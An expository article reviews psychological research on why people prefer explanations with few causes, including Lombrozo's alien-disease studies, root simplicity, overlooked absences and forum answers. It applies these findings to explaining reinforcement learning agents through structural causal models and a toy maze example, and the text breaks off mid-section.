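# Simple causal explanations for people, and how to give them for reinforcement learning agents

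## Reinforcement learning agents, causal models and explanations

A causal explanation answers a why-question by citing causes. Almost any event has a great many causes, but people usually mention only one or two when they explain it to each other. People now also ask why-questions about computer programs, including reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that collect reward. The field that tries to answer these questions, explainable reinforcement learning, has grown large, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. A good answer has to suit the person who asked and be true of the program, and an answer can do one without doing the other.

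### How an agent learns to act

An agent acts in an environment, such as a game. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which is a full description of it at that moment. The agent picks an available *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. In an arcade game, the reward can be the change in score. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability.

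Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the game ends at step $T$, the return from step $t$ on is

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

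Many agents get their policy by way of an action-value function, written $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent estimates $Q$ for every action and takes the action with the highest value. In the classic method, Q-learning, each step of experience corrects the estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

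Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate was 2, the agent received a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, and the estimate moves from 2 to 2.17. The procedure records how much return to expect but not where that return will come from, which matters when someone asks what an action was for.

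An agent often observes only part of the state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video game player who has to work out how an object is moving from cues on the current screen. Researchers therefore distinguish the state from the *observation*, the part of the state that the agent receives.

Explaining an agent depends greatly on what it observes. Until the early 2010s, most successful agents used features that people had designed by hand, such as positions and distances. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) instead trained a neural network on the screens of 1980s Atari games, without access to the games' internal state. Their program converted each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to grey, shrank it, and cropped it to 84 by 84. It then stacked the last four frames, because a single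 screen leaves much of the situation unclear, which gave the network $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers for every decision. The network produced one estimated value for each available action, and the games had between 4 and 18 actions.

The agent is trained from pixels, so each of its 28,224 input numbers gives the brightness of one spot at one moment, and none stands for "ball" or "enemy". This makes pixels poor causes to cite to a person.

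The method worked well enough that researchers followed it for years. The 2013 agents beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the test to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, and their agents reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The agents still failed at games that require long planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces this history up to a 2020 paper that reported success in 57 games. It also notes that a network trained for one of these games could not play another well.

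### Structural causal models

The usual tool for stating precisely what caused an agent's action is the *structural causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for each one to be explained. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, divide the variables into *exogenous* ones, whose values are set by factors outside the model, and *endogenous* ones, whose values are set by the equations. In their standard example of a forest fire, $L = 1$ if lightning strikes, $M = 1$ if an arsonist lights a match, and $F = 1$ if the forest burns. Dry wood and enough oxygen are part of the exogenous background. Given that background, the equation for the fire is $F = 1$ if $L = 1$ or $M = 1$, and $F = 0$ otherwise.

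The equal sign in such an equation works like an assignment in a computer program. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, but the equation does not imply that they depend on the fire. A *context* is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables, a property that *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates.

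An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) defines the resulting model as identical to the old one, except that the equation for $X$ becomes $X = x$. If someone prevented the lightning, $L$ would be 0 and the equation for the fire would reduce to $F = M$.

Deng and colleagues use sailors, fruit and scurvy to illustrate how intervening differs from observing. One can observe the sailors who happen to eat fruit or make every sailor eat it, and the two groups may differ in health for reasons unrelated to diet.

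A *counterfactual* goes back to one particular case and asks how it would have gone. Would this sick sailor have stayed healthy if he had eaten fruit? To answer, keep the exogenous variables as they were in his case, intervene on the fruit, and solve the equations again. Nobody can collect data on such a sailor, as Deng and colleagues point out. A software agent is easier in this respect, since one can run the same policy again on an altered input and read off the action. (What the game would have done next is a separate matter, and needs a model or a simulator of the game.)

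Whether $C$ counts as a cause of $E$ depends on which variables the model contains, and a person has to choose them. Halpern and Pearl accept that $C$ may cause $E$ in one model but not in a closely related one. They count this as a strength, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. For agents, the mathematics doesn't determine whether the variables should be pixels or guards. Deng and colleagues show that one can always write an agent's decision problem as a structural causal model, with the state, observation, action and reward at each step as variables, and that one can make the model coarser or finer to fit what one knows.

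### An agent in a maze

A small invented agent makes these definitions concrete. It walks through a maze in which guards patrol, and it carries a shield that can be on or off. Let $G = 1$ when a guard is near, $N = 1$ when the shield is off, and $A = 1$ when the agent turns back. The policy is a single equation:

$$A = G \times N$$

So the agent turns back exactly when a guard is near and the shield is off. Guards are near 10% of the time, the shield is off 90% of the time, and the two are independent.

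| Guard near ($G$) | Shield off ($N$) | Share of the time | Turns back ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 81% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 9% | 0 |

Right now a guard is near, the shield is off, and the agent turns back. Someone watching asks why.

Without the guard, $A$ would have been $0 \times 1 = 0$, and with the shield on, it would have been $1 \times 0 = 0$. These counterfactuals show that the action depended on both the guard being there and the shield being off. In a case this simple, both facts also pass the formal test for an actual cause.

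The example also shows why the direction of the equation matters. Whenever the agent turns back on its own, a guard is near. But if an engineer takes over the controls and makes the agent turn back at random moments, a guard will be near only 10% of the time, the usual rate, because the intervention replaces the equation for $A$ and doesn't affect $G$. The engineer could not tell from the perfect correlation alone whether guards cause the agent to turn back or the reverse.

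### What an explanation consists of

Philosophers call the event to be explained the *explanandum* and the causes cited for it the *explanans*. In the maze, the explanandum is $A = 1$, and the explanans could be $G = 1$, $N = 1$, or both.

Finding causes and choosing which ones to tell someone are separate tasks, as Miller (2018) stresses in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation. He calls extracting and displaying a causal chain "causal attribution", and a lay user may get nothing from it.

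A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. The second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008) defines an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the listener does not know for certain and that would be a cause of the event if it were true. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of a man with lung cancer who worked for years with asbestos. A listener who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres cause cancer, while one who knows about asbestos but not the job needs to hear where he worked with it.

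Halpern and Pearl also discuss a forest that burns down only if two arsonists both drop a match, an example that has the same structure as the maze agent's equation. Each arsonist is a cause of the fire, but Halpern and Pearl argue that naming only one does not explain it, at least for a listener with ordinary background knowledge, who would want to know about the accomplice. By the same reasoning, whether a single cause is enough to explain the agent's action depends on what the listener already knows. "A guard was near" is enough for a watcher who can see that the shield is off, but not for one who knows nothing about shields.

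The word "why" hides a further ambiguity. Someone who asks why the agent turned back may want to know any of these things:

- what in the input made it act (a guard was near and the shield was off);
- what the action was expected to lead to (staying clear of the guard, say, and collecting more reward later);
- how training produced a policy that reacts to guards at all (perhaps unshielded encounters cost it reward in thousands of earlier runs).

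The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, draws a similar distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". The second question has an answer for ball bearings, which somebody made round so that they would roll, but not for planets, which are round only because of physics. Saulières describes classifications of research on agents that make related distinctions. One separates the effect of the agent's perception on its behaviour from the choice of an action and its effect on the outcome, and another has a category for the learning process and past experience. Miller's example of a question about learning involves a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program can only point to its training examples.

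The three questions call for different evidence. To find out which parts of the input mattered, we change the input and run the policy again. To find the expected consequences, we look ahead using the agent's value estimates or a model of the game. To find the effect of training, we need the training record or new training runs. A correct answer to one question can mislead a person who had another in mind. For example, the guard may well have triggered the turn even if turning back gained the agent nothing. What follows covers inputs and expected consequences, but not the history of training.

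### Miller's review and the case for short answers

Psychologists and philosophers had studied everyday explanation for decades before their work reached artificial intelligence in any organised form. Miller's review, first circulated as a preprint in 2017, did much to introduce it. He surveyed over 250 publications and highlighted four findings that he believed most AI researchers didn't know about. People select one or two causes from a possibly endless number and treat those as the explanation. Their why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened instead of another. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. Explaining is also a social act, in which speakers adapt what they say to what the listener seems to believe.

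Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, show that whether an explanation helps depends on what the listener expected to happen instead. Saying that Mr Jones opened the window because he was hot helps someone who expected him to leave it shut, but not someone who expected him to switch on the air conditioner, since being hot would explain that too. Philosophers call the expected alternative the *foil*. A foil is an outcome that did not happen, whereas the counterfactuals used to establish causes start by changing a possible cause. In the maze, "rather than going on" and "rather than standing still" are different foils, and the equation for $A$ covers only the first, because it has no value for standing still.

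Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every plain why-question has a hidden foil. They hold that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive questions when something surprises them. Even when a question does have a foil, people often leave it unstated, so a program has to guess it.

The review is one scholar's synthesis of studies he chose for how current and relevant they seemed. His claim about "one or two causes" summarises other people's findings, so it is only as strong as their experiments.

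Miller and two co-authors supported his complaint about the field with a small survey of the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Of the 14 that had a method to evaluate, 10 reported no study with people. The three call their survey illustrative. Reinforcement learning researchers seem to have been slow to take up this research since then. Saulières, whose selection of papers runs to 2024, cites the observation that counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change in the input for the agent to act differently, are still under-represented in reinforcement learning.

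Someone who wants to answer the watcher at the maze should first know how strongly people prefer few causes, and when they want more. The explainer can then find the facts that caused the action, use the foil to drop those that made no difference to the contrast, and choose one or two of the remaining causes to mention. If the agent receives only pixels, rather than named variables as in the maze, someone has to turn the pixels into things a person can recognise before looking for causes. The last steps are to check that the short answer is true of the agent and to test whether people who receive it understand the agent any better.

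## How strongly people prefer few causes, and which causes they count

A preference for explanations with few causes is hard to test, because an explanation with fewer causes is usually also more likely to be true. Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) ran into this problem. They told people that a woman had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant, and the other was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. People rated the pregnancy higher, both on how good an explanation it was and on how probable it was.

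Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that someone who cared only about probability could have answered in the same way. If each of the four conditions independently has a 10% chance of being true of Cheryl, the chance that she is pregnant is 10%, while the chance that she has all three of the other conditions is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked people how probable each single condition was. In every case they used, the probabilities of the three conditions multiplied to less than the probability of the simple explanation.

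David Lagnado had tried to separate the two factors in his 1994 master's thesis by telling people the probability of each explanation. Most followed the probabilities and found the explanations equally good when the probabilities were equal, which suggests no preference for simplicity. But his 20 participants were computer science graduate students, and each saw the same problem in three versions (simple answer more likely, complex answer more likely, and both equally likely), so they could easily have guessed what the experiment was about.

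### One disease or two

Lombrozo used diseases on an invented planet so that participants' medical knowledge would help little. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. Participants picked the "most satisfying" explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs of diseases.

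96% of participants chose the single disease that explained both symptoms when they had no information about how common the diseases were. When Lombrozo asked them why, 39% said that it was more likely, 39% that one disease was enough to account for everything, and 17% that it was simpler. The first reason raises the same problem as the Cheryl example, because having one disease really is more likely than having two if all three are equally common and fairly rare.

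Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the other two ranged from 50 each to more than 600 each across eight conditions of 18 students. Overall, 71% of the students chose the single disease. The share fell as the pair became more likely, but even when the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease, 39% chose the single disease.

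Bayes' rule gives a standard to compare these choices with. Write $D_1$ for the single disease and $D_2 D_3$ for having both of the others. The odds between the two explanations, once we know the symptoms, are

$$\frac{P(D_1 \mid \text{symptoms})}{P(D_2 D_3 \mid \text{symptoms})} = \frac{P(\text{symptoms} \mid D_1)}{P(\text{symptoms} \mid D_2 D_3)} \times \frac{P(D_1)}{P(D_2 D_3)}$$

Either explanation would produce both symptoms with certainty, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and only the frequencies matter. In one condition, of 750 aliens, 50 had $D_1$, 268 had $D_2$ and 280 had $D_3$. The chance of $D_1$ is $50/750 = 0.067$, and the chance of having both $D_2$ and $D_3$, if they are independent, is $(268/750) \times (280/750) = 0.133$. The odds are 1 to 2, so someone who used only the frequencies would give the single disease a probability of 33%. But 67% of the students chose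 it, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so something other than the frequencies multiplied the odds by four.

Lombrozo estimated this bias from all eight conditions together. If $p$ is the share of people who choose the simple explanation and $r$ is the ratio of its probability to that of the complex one, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.31 + 0.80 \ln r$$

If a group's choices followed Bayes' rule exactly, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. The slope of 0.80 was not reliably different from 1, so the students seem to have given the frequencies roughly their proper weight. The constant was clearly above 0. It multiplies the odds of the simple explanation by $e^{1.31} \approx 3.7$ (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), which Lombrozo rounds to 4. The students therefore behaved as if they had been 79% confident in the simple explanation before they saw any frequencies.

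The table compares the choices in five of the conditions with two calculations, one from the frequencies alone and one that multiplies the odds by four.

| Odds, single disease to pair | Expected from frequencies | Expected with fourfold bias | Chose single disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
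| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

The fit is rough, as expected when one student can shift a percentage by more than 5 points. The calculation also treats the share of people who choose an explanation as a degree of belief. If everyone had the same fourfold bias and always picked the explanation that seemed more likely, the whole group would switch at odds of 1 to 4, but the choices changed gradually. So the 79% describes the group, and individual students may have had a much stronger bias or none.

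Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result well. On a separate problem, 69% of the students correctly worked out a joint probability, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair of diseases. About half of all the students justified their choice by saying it was more probable, including some who chose the single disease when it was less probable. Simplicity seems to have made an explanation look more probable to them, as well as more satisfying.

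### When the preference weakens

To compare the two explanations, the students had to multiply two frequencies or guess the product. Lombrozo next removed this step by telling a new group how many aliens had each *pair* of diseases. She used the condition with odds of 2 to 3, in which 61% of the earlier group had chosen the single disease. About 73 aliens had the relevant pair, and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% of the new group chose the single disease.

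The extra numbers may have only signalled that the question was about probability. To test this, Lombrozo gave another group the original frequencies but asked for the "most likely" explanation rather than the most satisfying one. In this group, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably lower than 61%, so the numbers for the pairs seem to have mattered more than the hint. The groups were small, with 48 students in total, but the difference between 61% and 17% is large. It suggests that adults rely on simplicity mainly when they can't easily see which explanation is more probable.

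Research with children fits this reading. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012), in *Occam's Rattle*, built a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter pretended to knock over a bag of chips, so that one or two fell into the toy out of sight. The light and the fan both came on, and she asked what had fallen in. With one blue, three red and three green chips in the bag, the blue chip was as likely an explanation as a red and a green together. With one blue, 18 red and 18 green, the red and green pair was six times as likely as the blue chip.

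The children were between almost four and six years old, and 16 of them in each condition passed a memory check. When the two explanations were equally likely, eight children said that a blue chip had fallen in and one said that a red chip and a green chip had. When the pair was six times as likely, ten named the pair and five the blue chip. So the children took account of the odds but leaned towards the single cause.

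The children's answers did not entirely fit a pure preference for few causes. In the equal condition, the other seven children gave neither of these answers. Across all four conditions, 12 children did the same, and only four of their answers failed to account for both the light and the fan. The other eight must have included the blue chip and at least one unnecessary chip.

Bonawitz and Lombrozo repeated the test with a mechanical claw. They first told the children that it picked up one chip or two equally often, and they kept the total number of chips the same in both conditions. Of 20 children in the equal condition, ten named the single chip and five named the pair. With odds of 1 to 6, six named the single chip and 13 named the pair. Each child did both conditions, but more than half repeated their first answer, so Bonawitz and Lombrozo used only the first answers.

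Adults who saw the original toy showed no preference for the single cause. Ten of 16 named the red and green pair when it was as likely as the single cause, and 15 of 16 did when it was six times as likely. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that adults could work out the odds from the bag and so did not need to rely on simplicity. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. Still, the adults' answers show that the fourfold bias does not hold in every situation.

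### Which causes people count

In all the cases so far, the explanation with fewer causes also had fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated these two ways of counting. *Node simplicity* counts every cause an explanation cites, while *root simplicity* counts only the root causes, those it cites without explaining.

Suppose Billy is tired because of insomnia and is losing weight because he has lost his appetite. If the insomnia and appetite loss arose separately, the explanation has two causes, and both are root causes. If depression caused both, the explanation has three causes but only one root cause. Someone who counts all causes should prefer the explanation without depression, while someone who counts only root causes should prefer the one with it.

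Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with alien diseases arranged in two ways:

- In the *chain*, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes both of the alien's symptoms.
- In the *diamond*, Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease. These two together cause the symptoms, and neither does so alone.

Aliens could also get Tritchet's and Morad's diseases without having Hummel's. Participants therefore chose between a fuller explanation, which started from Hummel's disease, and one in which the alien did not have Hummel's and had developed the other disease or diseases independently. They could also answer that the cause was unknown, but nobody did.

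| Structure | Explanation | All causes | Root causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hummel's led to Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Tritchet's arose independently | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | Hummel's led to Tritchet's and Morad's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Tritchet's and Morad's arose independently | 2 | 2 | 17% |

(The paper gives "3 vs. 2" when it discusses root simplicity in the diamond, but those figures count all causes. The root counts are 1 and 2.)

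Participants split about evenly between the two explanations in the chain, where both have the same number of root causes, and strongly preferred the one with Hummel's disease in the diamond, where it has one fewer root cause. Counting all causes would have favoured the explanation without Hummel's disease in both structures. The analysis included only 36 people, so the near-even split in the chain doesn't rule out a modest preference either way.

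The diamond also had a version of Cheryl's problem, because people may have thought that two diseases were unlikely to occur together unless something had caused both. In a larger experiment with 291 people, Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed participants 120 aliens, ten at a time, each marked with the diseases it had. Participants could see how often the diseases occurred together, so they didn't have to assume anything about independence. The odds ranged from 3 to 1 in favour of the explanation without Hummel's disease to 3 to 1 against it.

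In the chain, people chose each explanation about as often as its frequency warranted, which psychologists call *probability matching*. In the diamond, people chose the fuller explanation more often than matching predicts. When the other explanation was twice as frequent, matching would have led 33% to choose the fuller one, and 69% did. Across the diamond conditions, Pacer and Lombrozo estimated a prior of 0.69 for the explanation with one root (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.76). That prior multiplies the odds by about 2.2, a weaker bias than the factor of four in the written task. People in the diamond also gave the frequencies less weight than Bayes' rule requires, so the prior doesn't account for all of the gap between their choices and matching.

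The preference for one root also depends on how reliably the root produces its effects. Pacer and Lombrozo showed 117 other people the diamond, always with 36 aliens that fitted the explanation without Hummel's disease and 18 that fitted the fuller one. What varied was the difference that Hummel's disease made:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{both diseases} \mid \text{Hummel's}) - P(\text{both diseases} \mid \text{no Hummel's})$$

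In the strong version, 95% of aliens with Hummel's disease had both of the other diseases, compared with 36% of those without it, so $\Delta P$ was 0.59. In the weak version, the figures were 46% and 44%, so $\Delta P$ was 0.02. People chose the fuller explanation more often as $\Delta P$ rose. Even in the weak version, 53% chose it, well above the 33% that matching would give. The number of roots was the same each time, so it can't fully explain people's choices. Pacer and Lombrozo think people value a strong root cause because it helps them predict and control other events.

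Only 11% of participants in the first experiment described their choices in terms of simplicity. Even fewer did in the later experiments, sometimes to support the explanation with more root causes. Asking people whether they want a simple explanation may therefore be a poor way to predict which one they will prefer.

Pacer and Lombrozo excluded about half of their online participants from the main analyses for failing checks on whether they had understood the instructions. Looser checks gave similar results but restored only some of the excluded people, so the findings are best supported for people who read carefully.

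### How choosing a simple explanation affects memory

A preference for simple explanations can also change what people remember. In another version of the one-or-two-diseases task, Lombrozo showed 108 students pictures of 75 aliens for each disease, a few at a time, instead of giving them totals. After choosing an explanation for Treda's symptoms, the students estimated how common each disease was. The single disease had affected 5 of the 75 aliens (about 7%).

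When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the pair estimated the single disease at 8% on average, close to the true figure, while those who chose the single disease estimated it at 19%. When the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 10% and 29%. The difference in the second condition alone could have been chance, but the two conditions together showed a clear effect. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases didn't differ in this way, so the students who chose the single disease weren't just worse at estimating.

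One can read this in two directions. Choosing the simple explanation may have inflated the memory, or an inflated memory may have led people to choose it. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this by changing the order of the tasks. They showed the diamond to 168 people, some of whom chose an explanation first and then estimated the frequencies, while others estimated first. (The second group answered an unrelated question about a sneezing woman before estimating, so that both groups waited equally long.)

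The measure was how far people overstated how much more frequent the fuller explanation was than the other. When the two were equally frequent, people who chose the fuller explanation overstated its lead by more than the others did. The difference was about 14 aliens among people who estimated before explaining, and about 41 among those who explained first. The order also mattered when the fuller explanation was rarer, but not when it was more frequent. This is good evidence that committing to an explanation can distort memory, although people chose their own explanations, so those who chose differently may also have differed in other ways.

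A simple but wrong explanation of a program could make later evidence against it harder to notice. None of these experiments tested that directly, because participants picked an explanation themselves instead of receiving one from an expert.

### Counting root causes in the maze

These results suggest that an explanation should have few root causes, and that the number of links between a root cause and its effect matters less. The maze agent, with its guards and shield, shows how to apply this rule.

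"It turned back because a guard was near" cites one cause, which is a root. Adding "and the guard was near because its patrol passes through this corridor" makes a chain of two causes, with the patrol as the only root. People choosing between shorter and longer explanations of a chain showed no clear preference, so an explainer can include the patrol if the watcher wants to know about it, or leave it out. Adding "and the shield was off" to the original explanation gives it two roots, because whether the shield is off doesn't depend on the guard. It would still have two roots if the explainer also added the patrol.

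If the maze contained a trap that both called a guard and switched off the shield, the causal structure would match the diamond, because the agent turns back only when a guard is present and its shield is off. The explanation "It stepped on a trap, which called a guard and switched off its shield" cites three causes, but only the trap is a root cause. Based on the diamond results, people should prefer it to an explanation in which the guard was there and the shield was off by coincidence. The original maze has no such trap, so an explanation that gave the two facts a common cause would be false there, even though people would find it more attractive.

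The rule goes beyond the evidence in two ways. First, people in the experiments had to work out which diseases the alien had, so at most one of the explanations could be right. Someone explaining the agent already knows that the guard and the shield both mattered, and has to decide which to mention. Second, the explanation without Hummel's disease explicitly denied that the alien had it, whereas an ordinary short explanation leaves the deeper cause out. We can't tell from the experiments whether people feel that something is missing when a cause isn't mentioned.

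The experiments apply more directly to a watcher who has to guess. Suppose the watcher can't see the guard or the shield, and wrongly believes that a low battery would also make the agent turn back. The battery is low 3% of the time, while a guard is near with the shield off 9% of the time. Based on those frequencies, the probability that the battery was the cause would be $3/(3+9)$, or 25%. If the fourfold bias from the disease task carried over, the odds would shift from 3 to 9 to 12 to 9, and about 57% of watchers would blame the battery. An explainer could counter this by telling watchers that a guard is near with the shield off three times as often as the battery is low.

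## When people want more causes

People's preference for a single cause weakens in some tasks, and in others they prefer more causes. An explainer who doesn't know this may leave out too many causes. The exceptions also give clues about where the preference for a single cause comes from.

### Ignoring what is absent

A clock in a museum runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both faults. Worn gears always make a clock run slow, a winding malfunction always makes it skip hours, and nothing else causes either fault. In cases like this, people usually blame the one cause that explains both faults. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked whether people also think about the causes that are absent.

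Spelled out in full, the simple explanation is "misplaced spring-plugs, but no worn gears and no winding malfunction". The complex one is "worn gears and a winding malfunction, but no misplaced spring-plugs". Suppose each cause is present in a share $p$ of clocks, independently of the others. Both explanations would produce the faults with certainty, so the odds between them depend only on how common each combination is. Someone who ignores the absences compares one cause with two:

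$$p : p^2 = 1 : p$$

These odds favour the single cause however common the causes are. Someone who counts the absences gets a different result:

$$p(1-p)^2 : p^2(1-p) = (1-p) : p$$

The single cause is now the more probable explanation only if $p$ is below one half. When causes are common, a clock rarely lacks any of them, but the simple explanation requires it to lack two.

| Each cause present in | Simple to complex, absences ignored | Simple to complex, absences counted |
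|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | 20% to 4%, or 5:1 | 12.8% to 3.2%, or 4:1 |
| 80% of clocks | 80% to 64%, or 5:4 | 3.2% to 12.8%, or 1:4 |

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 291 adults both explanations in the full form, so counting the absences was the correct way to compare them. The adults answered on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers here mean a preference for the simple explanation. Anyone who counted the absences should have favoured the complex explanation at 80% as strongly as the simple one at 20%. But when people judged which explanation was more likely to have caused the faults, the average fell only from 1.84 at 20% to 1.13 at 80%. A second group judged which kind of clock they would be more likely to pick at random, and their average fell from 0.82 to 0.11, which is not reliably different from zero. Among the 96 people whose answers to the first question could show a pattern,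 43% favoured the simple explanation at both frequencies, and only 14% correctly switched to the complex one at 80%.

These results alone don't show that people overlook absences. People might assume that causes are rare whatever the experimenter tells them, or they might prefer explanations with fewer parts. So Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran two further studies that made the absences harder to ignore.

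In the second study, 389 people read scenarios such as one about three machines that sometimes need oil. In one version, machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes only mineral and C only synthetic, and both kinds are missing from the store-room. Refilling A explains this whether or not anyone also refilled B and C. In the other version, A takes four ounces of oil, B and C take two each, and exactly four ounces are missing. Refilling A explains this only if nobody also refilled B and C, because refilling all three would have used eight ounces. When each machine needed oil on 80% of days, the average preference for the simple explanation was 1.67 in the first version and 0.72 in the second. (The preprint's text swaps these two figures, but its regression coefficients fit only the order given here.) The share of people who switched correctly between rare and common causes rose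 from 16% to 34%, although 52% still favoured the simple explanation both times.

The third study had 302 participants. For one group, each machine was either on or not on. For the other, each machine was in high-power or low-power mode, and each mode used a stated number of watts, so neither state was an absence. When the causes were common, the first group favoured the complex explanation by 0.90, which was not reliably different from zero, and the second group favoured it by 1.89. The second group's preference was about as strong as their preference for the simple explanation when the causes were rare (2.19), as the correct calculation requires.

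That last result supports the idea that people overlook absences, but a simple preference for fewer causes would also explain it. In the two-mode version, both explanations name three modes, so that preference would not favor either one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that ease of processing may have contributed. The oil study is the cleaner comparison because the number of causes stayed the same in both versions, and its effect was smaller.

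Overlooking absences also can't account for the fourfold bias in Lombrozo's alien-disease task. Her calculation compared the probability of one disease with that of two, without counting absences, and the students still favoured the single disease more than those probabilities justified.

Ignoring absences is often sensible. If Alice fetches a glass of water, "she was thirsty" is enough, without adding that she wasn't watering her plants or putting out a fire. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that people leave absences out to save effort and because the answer is usually the same without them, as it is whenever the causes are similarly rare. Some of their participants described a rule of thumb instead. One thought the complex explanation was less likely because it needed two events rather than one.

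### Everyday answers with several causes

In the clock and alien puzzles, people have to work out what happened. Someone who asks a question online instead has to judge an answer in which another person supplies the causes. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues got a surprising result with this second task in 2017, and returned to it in 2023 in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*.

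For their 2017 work, the same four researchers took eight questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. They chose three answers to each question and had 235 people each rate one answer. Answers that cited more root causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), although people in the alien-disease experiments had preferred fewer root causes. Longer answers also got higher ratings (0.60), and answers that seemed to have gaps got lower ones (−0.65).

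Forum answers differ in many ways. After the researchers controlled for how well written people thought each answer was, length no longer predicted its rating, and the number of root causes predicted it only weakly. They therefore ran an experiment with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population kept rising under the one-child policy. Answer A was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Answer B was that people were living longer and that rich couples could pay the fines. A third answer combined A and B.

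For all six questions, people rated the joined answer above the average of the two separate ones. They rated it reliably higher than the better of the two for three questions, and never lower than either. On average, 75 of the 90 people gave joined answers higher ratings. Many of these answers cited more causes than people had said a good answer should have. But joining two answers also makes the text longer and more detailed, so the experiment can't show that the extra causes alone raised the ratings.

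The researchers suggest that people wanted the outcome to seem inevitable. If $H$ is the set of causes an explanation cites and $E$ is the event, adding a cause to $H$ can never make $H$ more probable, since more things have to be true. But it usually raises $P(E \mid H)$, the chance of the event if the cited causes were present. Suppose two independent causes are each present half the time, and each brings about the event 60% of the time when present. If only the first is present, the chance of the event is 60%. If both are, it is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 84%, but the probability that the cited causes are present drops from 50% to 25%.

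This difference may reconcile the two sets of findings. In the alien and clock tasks, every explanation guaranteed its effects, so an extra cause could not make them more likely and only made the explanation less probable. Readers of a forum answer tend to assume that the causes are real and ask whether they are enough.

That assumption can mislead people. Part of answer B depended on a falling death rate, but China's death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. People who favor an answer for having more causes don't necessarily check whether each one is true.

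In their five 2023 experiments, Zemla and colleagues found that people prefer simpler explanations less strongly when the explanations include *mechanisms*, which are accounts of how a cause brings about its effect. They reason that mechanisms let people judge an explanation by how well it shows how something works, as well as by how likely it is to be right. An explanation with more causes has more links to describe, so it can show more of how the thing works.

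### Simple explanations seem likelier, complex ones seem to fit better

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, directly tested whether people treat the two probabilities differently. They told 71 people about elves with two symptoms. A Yewlie infection can cause both symptoms, while Hepz's disease can cause one and Aeona's syndrome the other. Participants had no information about how common the diseases were or how often they produced their symptoms.

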